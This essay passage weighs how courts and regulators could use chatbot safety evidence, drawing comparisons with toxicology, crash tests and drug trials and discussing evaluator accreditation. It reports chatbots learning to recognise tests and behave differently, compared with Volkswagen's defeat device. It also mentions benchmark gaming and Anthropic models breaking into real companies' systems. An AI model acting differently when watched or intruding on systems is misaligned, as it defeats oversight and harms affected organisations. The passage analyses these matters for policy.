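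### How toxicology, engineering and medicine compare

Defenders of present methods can reply that courts often accept imperfect science. Toxicologists predict harm to people from experiments on rats, engineers estimate injuries from crash-test dummies, and regulators approve medicines before anyone knows all the side effects. If the law required certainty, it could not deal with chemicals, cars or medicines.

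A test doesn't have to copy reality, but these fields have ways of allowing for the difference. Toxicologists, for example, often estimate a safe dose for people by taking the highest dose that did no harm to animals and dividing it by 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people.

A regulator could do something similar with chatbot forecasts and require a margin as large as OpenAI's worst error, a factor of 21. The replay method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so with that margin the strictest limit it could support is about one in 10,000. If the example service's 60 million monthly EU users each sent 100 messages a month, that limit would allow 600,000 failures a month. The method is therefore good enough for common, minor failures but far too weak for answers that could kill somebody.

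Test awareness in chatbots closely parallels the Volkswagen emissions case. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The EU now also measures new cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A similar remedy for chatbots could be to sample real conversations and use test accounts that look like any others.

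Medicine is the hardest comparison for chatbot providers because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while chatbot tests mostly measure replies. A provider that had only those tests would not know how its chatbot affects people. Checks on drugs also continue after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

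Data on injuries also let courts reason about causes. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Daubert*, the appeals court asked whether the morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because only then would it be the more likely cause in any one case. Suppose that, over a year, 30 in 100,000 teenagers in crisis who didn't use a chatbot attempted suicide, compared with 50 in 100,000 similar teenagers who used one. The chatbot would account for 20 of the 50 attempts, or 40%, so the statistics alone would not prove any one family's case. If the rate among users were 70 in 100,000, the chatbot would account for 40 of the 70, or 57%. Such figures are hard to obtain for chatbots, partly because people already in crisis may be more likely to use one.

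A researcher can copy a chatbot conversation, change one sentence and run both versions hundreds of times, as AISI did with Mythos 5's notes, but nobody can copy a patient to test a drug this way. Courts should therefore expect better evidence about what makes a chatbot fail than about what makes a drug fail, even though the evidence about injuries is worse for chatbots.

### Standards and outside evaluators in 2026

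A laboratory that tests phone chargers can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. An outside body then checks its staff, equipment and methods, including how it estimates measurement error. The Code of Practice requires qualified, independent evaluators for the most capable models, but it doesn't require accreditation, so a court would have to judge each evaluator's competence itself.

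Governments are working on common methods. AISI says the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice. In October AISI published its own view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests. The paper warns against basing policy decisions about safety on benchmark results alone.

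Accreditation would help prevent careless testing, but it would not fix a badly chosen test. An accredited laboratory could run 3,000 short typed conversations perfectly and still learn nothing about three-hour voice conversations. A standard for chatbots should therefore specify which claims each method can support. It could start with frequent failures that clinicians can define, such as when a chatbot stops urging a suicidal user to get help.

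Outside evaluators also need enough access to find what the provider missed. Anthropic agreed to give the research group METR wide access to transcripts and staff only after its models had broken into real companies' systems. The access is for an initial eight weeks, though Anthropic said METR could have as much time as it considered necessary, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR can learn far more this way than a regulator would from a table of scores.
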